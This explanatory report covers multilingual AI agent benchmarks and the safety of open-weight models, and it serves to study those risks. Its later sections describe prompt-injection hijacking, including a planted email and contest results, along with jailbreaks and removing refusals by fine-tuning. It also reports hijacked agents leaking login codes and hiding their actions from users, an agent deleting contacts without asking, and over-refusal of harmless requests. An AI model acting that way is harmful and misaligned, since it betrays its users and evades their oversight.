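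Caciolai and colleagues weight the two groups by their number of failed runs and attribute 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation and 10% to the checker. Five human reviewers looked at 140 of the classifications and agreed with 128. Across all tasks, including those that Claude also failed in English, translation errors made about 6.4% of task-language combinations unsolvable.

These shares apply only to Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody has produced them for the open models, whose larger losses may have a different mix of causes. But all seven agents worked from the same translations, so translation errors are unlikely to explain why Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost twice as many points as Gemini.

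Some cases are hard to categorize. One user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US", and the phone has two American contacts. In English, the singular "contact" conflicts with the data, so Claude asked which one to delete. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian have no articles and usually do not mark plurals, so the translated phrase can refer to one contact or several, and Claude deleted both. Caciolai and colleagues count this as a translation error because the translation lost a clue. But a native speaker might well write the same sentence, and an agent should ask before an irreversible deletion when the request could mean two things. If many of the failures attributed to translation are like this one, classifying them that way understates how often agents would fail real users.

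Other translation errors are plain mistakes. The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese translations turned a request for events "whose titles begin with 'Research'" into a request about job titles. Claude filtered by job title, found nothing and failed all nine attempts.

### An argument in the wrong language

An agent can understand a request perfectly and still fail because it passes one word to a tool in the wrong language. Suppose a Spanish-speaking passenger asks for a Saturday flight from Lisbon to Berlin in "clase turista", which means economy class. The airline's search tool accepts the cabin values `economy` and `business`. The agent calls

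`search_flights(origin="LIS", destination="BER", date="2026-12-12", cabin="turista")`

The tool, the airports and the date are correct, and "turista" is what the passenger said. A strict tool returns an error that lists the accepted values, and the agent can try again with `economy`. A lenient tool searches for flights whose cabin is "turista", finds none and returns an empty list. The agent may then tell the passenger that there are no flights on Saturday, and the passenger has no reason to suspect a language problem.

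This error is called a parameter-value mismatch. Caciolai and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, MLCL, that separates it from failures to understand the request. The distinction is useful because the two errors need different fixes. A model that misunderstands Spanish needs better training, but a harness can fix a mismatch with a short table that converts "turista" to `economy` before the call.

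*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) includes such a conversion. The agent sees translated values, and software changes its arguments back to English before the tool runs. Wrong arguments were then rare, occurring about 0.9 times per 100 agent turns even with the whole environment translated. Missed actions and violations of the company's rules each occurred more than six times per 100 turns.

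The opposite mismatch occurs when the data are in the user's language and the agent searches in English. BabelArena includes shopping tasks with translated product catalogues and a search tool that looks for words matching the query. In low-resource languages, between 54% and 69% of searches returned nothing, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 17% in English. On one Telugu task, Qwen3.8-Max first searched in English and found no products. It eventually tried Telugu terms and put the correct four items in the cart, but it took 201 tool calls, compared with 25 for the same task in English, a difference that a pass-or-fail score does not capture.

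### Translating one layer at a time

SEATauBench adapts τ²-bench, the customer-service test with airline, retail and telecom tasks, to Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Chinese. Its agents are OpenAI's closed GPT-5-mini and two open models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Nguyen and colleagues translated different parts of the environment to see which caused problems.

| What is translated | Average pass@1 |
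|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 |
| The conversation | 0.61 |
| Tool descriptions only | 0.55 |
| Conversation, tools, company rules and data | 0.51 |

Scores barely fell when agents talked to the customer in another language but the rules and data stayed in English. Translating everything lowered scores by 11 points. The average for translated tool descriptions is misleading because it covers only two of the three agents. It appears to leave out Kimi K2.5, which had the best English score. In the detailed results, the other two averaged 0.58 in English, so translating the tool descriptions lowered their average by about 3 points. Kimi K2.5's average rose slightly, from about 0.75 to 0.78.

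Nguyen and colleagues found a larger drop when they mixed languages within one set of tools. Average pass@1 fell from 0.68 to 0.55 when some tools were described in Thai, others in Vietnamese, Indonesian or Chinese, and the rest in English. Most of the loss came with the first added language. The size of the drop is uncertain because the starting figure of 0.68 is hard to reconcile with the 0.58 that the same two agents averaged in the main English runs. This problem could affect companies that combine tools from suppliers in several countries, but it is less of a risk for those that translate all their tools into one language.

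Full translation lowered scores most on retail tasks. Qwen3-235B fell from 0.58 to 0.25, GPT-5-mini from 0.66 to 0.51 and Kimi K2.5 from 0.56 to 0.48. GPT-5-mini, the closed model, lost less than Qwen3-235B but more than Kimi K2.5. Faulty data may have contributed, since an audit after the experiments found that 2,849 of 14,890 product names in customers' orders did not match the translated catalogue. But these errors don't seem to be the main cause, because Qwen3-235B did no better in Filipino, which had by far the fewest, than in Vietnamese, which had the most.

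The simulated customer is another source of error, because it is also a language model and works less well in other languages. It made a serious mistake in 21% of English conversations and in 23% to 31% of fully translated ones. Some of these mistakes help the agent and others make its task harder or impossible, so they can raise or lower the scores.

English scores correlated strongly with average success in the other five languages (0.90 to 0.96), but much less strongly with consistency across repeated attempts (only 0.49 for Thai). Each correlation is based on just nine combinations of model and domain. A company could reasonably use English results to shortlist agents, but it would need repeated tests in its customers' language to know whether an agent is dependable.

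### Failure types and token costs in 23 languages

BabelArena covers more languages than the other three benchmarks. It has 699 tasks in 23 languages, which Kuang and colleagues divide into high-, medium- and low-resource groups by how much text in each language is available to language models. The low-resource languages are Belarusian, Punjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Burmese, Lao, Tamil and Telugu. The five models tested averaged 5.7 to 9.5 points lower in this group than in the high-resource group. Some of this loss may come from worse translations. A language model graded the translations in the medium- and low-resource languages, without a human expert, and gave the low-resource ones an average of 3.91 out of 5.

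Kuang and colleagues also had a model label the main error in 1,600 failed runs in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Wrong or incomplete final results were the most common error in all four languages, but in Thai and Tamil agents more often misused tools or repeated the same steps without progress. Only 3% to 5% of each model's failures were explicitly about language, such as replying in the wrong language. Performance fell mostly because ordinary agent errors became more frequent, so a developer who looks only for garbled or mistranslated replies will miss most of the problem.

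Even when a model completes a task, it uses more tokens in many languages than in English because of the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Developers build a tokeniser by finding sequences of characters that occur often in a large collection of text and giving each its own token. If the collection is mostly English, a common English word becomes a single token, while a Telugu word may be split into many. In the worst case, the tokeniser splits the word into individual bytes. A Telugu character takes three bytes in the standard encoding, so a short word can use more than ten tokens.

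Kuang and colleagues measured token use on a set of everyday service tasks. The fixed text at the start of each task (instructions, tool descriptions and the first request) took 1.89 to 2.51 times as many tokens in the low-resource languages as in English, depending on the model. Over the whole task, input was 1.69 to 2.06 times the English figure and output was 1.15 to 1.66 times. The number of turns was nearly the same, so most of the increase came from the same content taking more tokens.

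The effect on price can be large. In the earlier example, an attempt with a closed model cost $2.40, half for input and half for output. At the ratios for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.06 times the input and 1.66 times the output, the same attempt would cost about $4.46. The extra tokens also fill the context window sooner, so an agent with a fixed token budget gets less work done in Burmese than in English. Hosting an open model privately does not avoid this, because the owner's hardware still has to process every token.

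### Web tasks in Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic

The widest differences between open and closed models appear on LoWAgent (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, *LOWAGENT*, 2026), a benchmark of tasks on six purpose-built websites, including a shop, a railway booking service and a government portal. Each site has the same code and underlying records in every language. In one example, an agent that had to buy a product within a price limit applied the price filter on the English site, but skipped it on the Bengali site and chose an item over the limit.

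The table shows the English success rate on the 450 text tasks and the drop in percentage points for each language. The last column is the average drop divided by the English score.

| Model | Access | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | closed | 86.4% | 3.7 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 85.3% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 9.3 | 16.6 | 12% |
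| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 83.6% | 11.2 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | open | 64.2% | 14.4 | 10.4 | 15.1 | 33.3 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 52.9% | 9.8 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | open | 45.1% | 13.1 | 8.7 | 11.8 | 15.8 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 40.9% | 16.0 | 11.6 | 12.7 | 34.5 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | open | 12.7% | 1.8 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 26% |

GPT-6 Luna lost about as many percentage points as the two larger Gemma models, but every open model lost a larger share of its English score than any closed one. However, the open models have at most 27 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025, while the closed ones are from 2026. These results show what someone with modest hardware and an older open model can expect, but they give little indication of how Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 would do in Amharic.

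Pop-ups were a larger obstacle than language. When Monjur and colleagues added a cookie notice and an advertisement that the agent had to dismiss, Gemini's success rate fell below 20% in all five languages.

### Openness, size or training data

Publishing a model's weights does not change how well it handles Hindi or any other language. If open models lose more performance than closed ones outside English, the cause must be something that often accompanies openness, such as smaller size or less training in other languages.

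Size alone does not explain the results. On OmnilingualGAIA2, Kimi K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, lost 12.3 points and Gemma 4 31B lost 11.9. The number of parameters active for each token may matter more for small models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates 3 billion parameters per token, lost 18.4 points, while the dense Qwen3.6-27B lost 12.0.

There is better evidence for training data. OpenAI has described the training text of its gpt-oss models as mostly English. On LoWAgent, gpt-oss-20b beat Gemma 3 27B by 11 points in English but trailed it by about 3 in Amharic. Multilingual knowledge tests show a similar weakness. The usual one is MMMLU, in which translators put the multiple-choice questions of an older English test, MMLU, into 14 other languages. CAISI ran it in late 2025 alongside the English MMLU-Pro:

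| Model | Access | MMLU-Pro | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 89.8 | 87.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 90.2 | 83.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 89.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open | 89.0 | 82.2 |
| gpt-oss | open | 85.5 | 77.7 |

The two tests have different questions, so subtracting one column from the other does not give a cross-lingual gap, but the distances between models are still informative. Kimi K2 Thinking was half a point behind GPT-5 in English and 4.5 points behind on MMMLU, but the closed Claude Opus 4 was almost as far behind there. gpt-oss stood out, trailing GPT-5 by 10 points on MMMLU and by about 4 in English.

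Knowledge tests can overstate how well a model works as an agent in other languages. A multiple-choice question requires the model to understand one short text, while an agent has to interpret requests, rules and tool results at every step. If a change of language lowers an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 98%, its chance of completing twenty independent steps falls from 82% to 67%. A loss that is barely noticeable on MMMLU could therefore be serious in a long task.

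Monjur and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 450 LoWAgent tasks in all five languages, rewarding an action when it had the same effect as the correct one. On other tasks from the same websites, both models improved by about 5 points, with larger gains in Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic than in English. Better knowledge of the websites should have helped about equally in every language, so some of the gap between English and the other four languages probably came from a lack of practice in those languages. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar sites.

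Anyone can do this kind of training with an open model, and several organisations use it to build models for particular languages. AI Singapore, for instance, makes its SEA-LION models by training open models such as Gemma and Llama further on Southeast Asian text. None of the four agent benchmarks tested such a model. SEATauBench would be a natural choice for this, since its makers want to help Southeast Asian countries develop their own AI. The test would have to include English, because further training on regional text can improve a model's Thai while weakening the tool use it learned earlier.

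## Safety experiments: hijacked agents, refusals and altered weights

Further training can adapt an open model to Thai, but it can also remove the model's refusals. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest two reasons why open-weight models tend to be less safe than closed ones. First, some developers gave their open models weak safety training, though newer releases suggest that developers can fix this. Second, developers cannot stop people from altering a downloaded model, and the download does not include the filters and monitoring that closed providers run on their servers. The most durable safeguard tested so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This worked well in an experiment on biological knowledge, but had only a small effect when Moonshot tried it to limit hacking skill.

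### How an email can take over an agent

In agent hijacking, an attacker turns an agent against its user by placing instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in program code. Suppose an airline passenger asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the passenger's booking reference to a stranger. The request and the email both reach the model as tokens in the same context, so training has to teach the model to act on the request and treat the email only as information.

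CAISI's early hijacking tests used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. Each scenario combines a task from the user with a planted task from the attacker. Measuring whether the agent completes each task is useful because an agent that ignored all its email would be safe from this attack but would fail any user task that required reading it.

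CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one kind of attack, DeepSeek's R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. DeepSeek has since replaced all three models, so these figures are only a starting point for judging newer ones.

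### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Fixed lists of attacks go out of date as developers train against them and attackers find new ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* therefore recommends contests in which people attack current models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed one such contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

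The participants hijacked every model at least once. After the contest, the researchers reran up to 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models and two others. The table shows the results they report for some of these models.

| Model | Access | Success rate in the contest | Success rate of the rerun attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 8.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 4.8% | 30% |
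| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 1.3% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | open | — | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | closed | — | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | not in the contest | 16% |

Open models were generally easier to hijack, but a closed model had the worst result in the contest. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on a model's family and training than on its capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking both score about 85% on GPQA-Diamond, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, was much more resistant in the reruns, although this comparison favours it somewhat because no contestant had designed attacks against it.

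A success rate of 0.5% per attempt may still be too high for an agent that reads messages from strangers all day. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 4.5 and a 99% chance against Kimi K2 Thinking. This calculation overstates the risk for some tasks, since participants found no successful attack on Opus in 24 of 37 scenarios despite averaging more than 300 attempts on each. The contest also gave attackers an unusual advantage by showing them the agent's conversation and telling them exactly which action to trigger.

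The reruns help test the worry that attackers could practise on a downloaded model and then use their attacks against closed ones. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on other models. This is only partly reassuring, because the contestants used the models through a web page. Someone who has the weights can also study the model's internal calculations, and the contest did not test attacks developed that way.

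### Newer open agents

The best open models have become harder to hijack since then. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated workspace, with four attacker tasks hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. For each combination of task and location, it selected the most effective of 31 public attacks against each model and tried it in new scenarios. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

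Public attacks, like benchmark questions, can end up in training data, so CAISI also ran software that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open models but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model.

CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' filters switched on, and the open models without added filters. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between a closed service and its own copy of GLM-5.2, but it does not show how much of the remaining gap comes from the models themselves.

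Operators can partly protect an open model from hijacking by adding instructions to its prompt. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the American company's first open-weight model, which has 501 billion parameters and was released in November. The report gives two hijacking rates for Beam, 3.1% and 3.6%, which fell to 0.3% and 0.0% when the prompt included a policy on such attacks. These are the developer's own results, but other researchers have also found that prompt instructions help. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models through long command-line tasks containing planted instructions. On a subset chosen because attacks often succeeded, warnings in the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate filter models reduced it only to about 44%.

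The warnings also made some agents worse at their ordinary tasks. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 3.2% to 41.9% of runs across the full benchmark, depending on the model, and no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. An operator therefore can't count on an agent to report an attack. INFUSE provides little evidence on how the best open models compare with closed ones, because its open models are older and have at most 32 billion parameters. Its rates also aren't comparable with the contest's, which count every failed attempt by every participant.

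### The same text from a user and from a tool

Agents also read descriptions of their tools, which strangers may have written. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (June 2026) tested whether ten open models respond differently to the same malicious text depending on where it appears. In each of 98 cases, they put the text in the user's message in one run and in a tool's description or output in the other. The model had the same tools in both runs, and software checked whether it made the harmful call. Without the malicious text, no model made the call.

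The table shows how often seven of the models followed the text.

| Model | Text from a tool | Same text from the user |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.3% | 36.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 37.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.6% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.2% | 73.1% |

Seven of the ten models followed the text clearly less often when it came from a tool. GLM-4.6 and gpt-oss-20b showed no clear difference. gpt-oss-120b followed it clearly more often, by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 18).

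An agent should give text from its user more weight than text from a tool, so a large difference between the columns is partly a good sign. But the first column is a better guide to the risk of hijacking. Qwen3-235B followed tool text much less often than user text, but still did so in 59.2% of cases, more often than gpt-oss-120b.

The source of the text made less difference for models that developers advertise for tool use. Their success rates averaged 11.6 points lower for tool text, compared with 35.8 points lower for general-purpose models. This fits the idea that training an agent to follow tool descriptions also makes it more likely to follow malicious ones, though each group had only five models.

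Where the text appeared in the tool also mattered. The models advertised for tool use followed malicious text in 53.3% of cases when it was in a tool's description and 6.7% when it was in the tool's output. For the general-purpose models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. They tested descriptions and outputs on different sets of cases, 50 and 24 respectively, so differences in the tasks or wording may account for part of the gap. The finding is still useful to companies, which usually have more control over the tools they install than over the emails their agents read.

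The success rate of attacks depends heavily on the test. Attacks on the same ten models succeeded 16% to 73% of the time in Syed and Yasaei's own cases with malicious tool descriptions, but 1.8% to 20.8% of the time in a second set of cases based on real tools. The study included no closed models, so it can't show whether openness affects these rates.

### Requests a model should refuse

In a refusal test, the user intends harm. Testers send a model harmful requests and count how many it helps with. They often repeat the test with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. In the September 2025 evaluation, NIST reported that R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

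CAISI's 2026 results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. With only 30 requests, one answer changes the compliance rate by more than three percentage points.

GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten agent tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Security testers do this kind of work legitimately, and the tasks did not state a malicious purpose, so refusing would not always be right. But the result shows that a model can refuse short, openly malicious requests and still do similar work when it is presented as a technical task, which refusal tests made up of single questions can miss.

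GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored the answers on whether they complied and how much relevant detail they gave. It did not check their accuracy, so some answers it counted as compliant may have been wrong and of little use to an attacker.

Other leading Chinese models had weaker safeguards in 2026. In July, American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They found that its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that adversarial testing through DeepSeek's own service got past V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time.

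Reflection AI reports better results for Beam, which refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over several kinds of harm. Both numbers are necessary because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Reflection AI also reports that Beam has the highest refusal rate among the open models with the best trade-offs between the two. Beam still failed to refuse or redirect about one harmful request in nine. It also did not fulfil nearly one harmless request in five, though this figure may overstate the nuisance for ordinary users if the harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones.

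### What better training can fix

Refusal and resistance to hijacking vary too much among open models for openness to be the main cause. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models that CAISI tested alongside it, and all of them are open-weight. Closed models also vary, and contestants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro 17 times as often per attempt as Claude Opus 4.5. The US models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation included an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and TechRepublic reports that the US models complied 5% to 12% of the time under public jailbreaks. If that range includes gpt-oss, an open model was refusing about as reliably as closed ones more than a year ago.

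Published scores often combine the effects of the model and the provider's filters. Testers would have to run the same weights with and without the filters to separate them. Anzen Research warned in its August 2026 audit of Kimi K3 that some of the audit's refusal figures measure the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. A person who downloads K3 because it refused a request on a hosted service may find that their own copy does not refuse it.

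Better safety training would help most users of open models, because most of them don't want to remove it. It would especially help against hijacking, where the person running the model is the victim and wants the protection to work. But someone who wants help with a crime would want to remove the training, and an open model gives them full control over the weights.

### Why safeguards can come off a downloaded model

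A closed provider can protect its model in several layers. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller models that look for dangerous requests and answers) on its servers, study suspicious patterns of use, and close accounts. A downloaded model comes with only the first of these layers, the trained refusals.

Those refusals are also easier to change than the model's underlying knowledge. A model learns most of what it knows from huge amounts of text during its initial training. Later safety training uses far less data and makes the model more likely to refuse certain requests, but most of that knowledge remains. Anyone who has the weights can use the same kind of training to make refusals unlikely, which makes the knowledge available again. Customers of a closed model can train it only as far as its provider allows.

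The developer can't monitor a copy running on a private machine, because the copy doesn't need to send it any requests or answers. The developer also has no account to close, and can't make anyone install a safer version if it publishes one.

CAISI treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It measured only what people could get the model to do with prompts, and did not test a version with the refusals removed.

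### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can estimate the effect of such changes by making them before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI before gpt-oss was released in August 2025, and describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. In a method they call malicious fine-tuning, they removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields.

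For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered models with closed and open ones on tests of dangerous capability.

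The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what was possible in biology but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

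The experiment was demanding because OpenAI used its own training software and expertise, which few attackers could match. Failure under those conditions is better evidence of safety than an ordinary refusal test. But it isn't a permanent upper limit, because training methods improve and an attacker can later connect the same weights to better tools. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and outsiders can't repeat its tests exactly because it didn't release the altered models.

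The conclusion is about gpt-oss, and open models have since become much stronger. By July 2026, CAISI had rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released six months after gpt-oss. Learning what malicious fine-tuning could do with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would require repeating the experiment on them. The comparison with other open models also becomes easier to pass with every release, because a new model passes if it adds little to the strongest one already available. Reflection AI used a similar standard for Beam, which it assessed against the risks that already existed.

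### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to survive deliberate changes to the weights. Researchers have tried to build it into the later stages of training, but many of these defences failed after a few dozen steps of further training, where each step is one update to the parameters. Developers can also filter the data before training, removing dangerous material so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes more data and computation than training it to stop refusing.

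In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The filtered models scored much lower on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after initial training.

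This is strong evidence that filtering makes an attack harder, but an attack may still be possible. The researchers stopped at 300 million tokens, and a well-funded attacker could continue. The models were also far smaller than today's leading open ones. A model with hundreds of times as many parameters might learn the missing facts from fewer examples or infer some of them from harmless text that the filter left in.

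The main weakness was that the filtered models could still use the information removed from their training data when the researchers put it in the prompt. This limits the protection especially for agents with web search, although open models in the medical tests described earlier gained little from searching when a filter blocked the published review. Data filtering may therefore protect best where dangerous information is scattered over many sources and an agent would have to combine it correctly.

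### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot filtered the training data of one of the strongest open models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's account. Moonshot noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

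Moonshot then tested the model on an unpublished set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model passed a task if it could run code of its choosing on the target within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives results for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |
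| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Maier credits Moonshot for publishing results with and without a safeguard, which developers rarely do. Filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, though. The unfiltered build gained about 57 points and the released model gained about 48.

It may not have removed even that much. The four percentages match 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks out of 21. If the test has 21 tasks, the two builds of K3.1 Pro differ by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The same percentages could come from a test with a larger multiple of 21 tasks, which would make the difference more reliable. Moonshot could settle this by publishing the number of tasks and the results of repeated runs.

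Filtering probably had less effect here than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Second, exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory about how it fails and testing that theory. A good programming agent needs the same abilities, and Moonshot deliberately kept the training that develops them. Facts about a pathogen, by contrast, are of little use for other tasks, so a developer can leave them out with little effect on the model's other abilities.

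Moonshot justifies releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that the model remains behind closed ones that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument about defenders seriously but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models, because it rests on Moonshot's internal test.

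Nobody appears to have published a test of whether further training restores the skill that Moonshot removed. Researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered builds the same additional security training and measure how quickly the difference disappears, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered build. Outsiders can still train the released model and measure how far it improves. That may be the more important question, because an attacker who restored only the removed skill would gain about ten points, while further training could take the model beyond the unfiltered build's 90.5%. Moonshot's comparison does not show how much effort that would take.

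## Offensive cybersecurity evaluations

Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill with its own unpublished test. Government institutes and independent researchers have tested how well open-weight models attack computer systems, and most of their 2026 results put the best open models about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. By December, K3.1 Pro could sometimes take over a small simulated company network without human help, but OpenAI's newest models had already broken into a much better protected one.

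Attacking a network tests whether an agent can use tools over a long task, explore, keep track of what it finds and recover from dead ends. Software can check whether the agent reached its target. The same skill can be directly misused, so Britain's AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar skills.

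### Narrow tasks and simulated networks

AISI's narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. To compare models over time, AISI uses 70 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty:

| Level | Tasks | Experience a person would typically need |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | Technical background, little security knowledge |
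| Apprentice | 25 | 1 to 3 years in security |
| Practitioner | 19 | 3 to 10 years |
| Expert | 8 | More than 10 years |

A model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score is the average success rate. The choice of tasks can change the ranking of models. In late 2025, for example, CAISI found that OpenAI's open gpt-oss scored higher than the closed Claude Opus 4 on the Cybench benchmark (49.5% to 46.9%) but 24 points lower on CVE-Bench.

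A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for one attempt at a narrow task. AISI reports how many steps a model completes on average, usually over ten runs. TechInformed points out that the steps don't all involve the same amount of work. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so an agent that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

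The Last Ones is easier than a real attack. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. A company's security team might lock out an intruder after one clumsy attempt, but an agent in the range can keep trying until its tokens run out. The designers also built in a route to the target. Success in this range is therefore evidence that a model can attack a small, weakly protected network once it has a way in, but not that it could defeat an alert security team.

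### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open models with earlier closed ones.

| Open model | Closed match on narrow tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

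AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the cybersecurity frontier even at release. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month figure.

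AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The gap had therefore narrowed, even though closed models improved quickly up to February 2026. AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would also match the larger jump closed models made in April.

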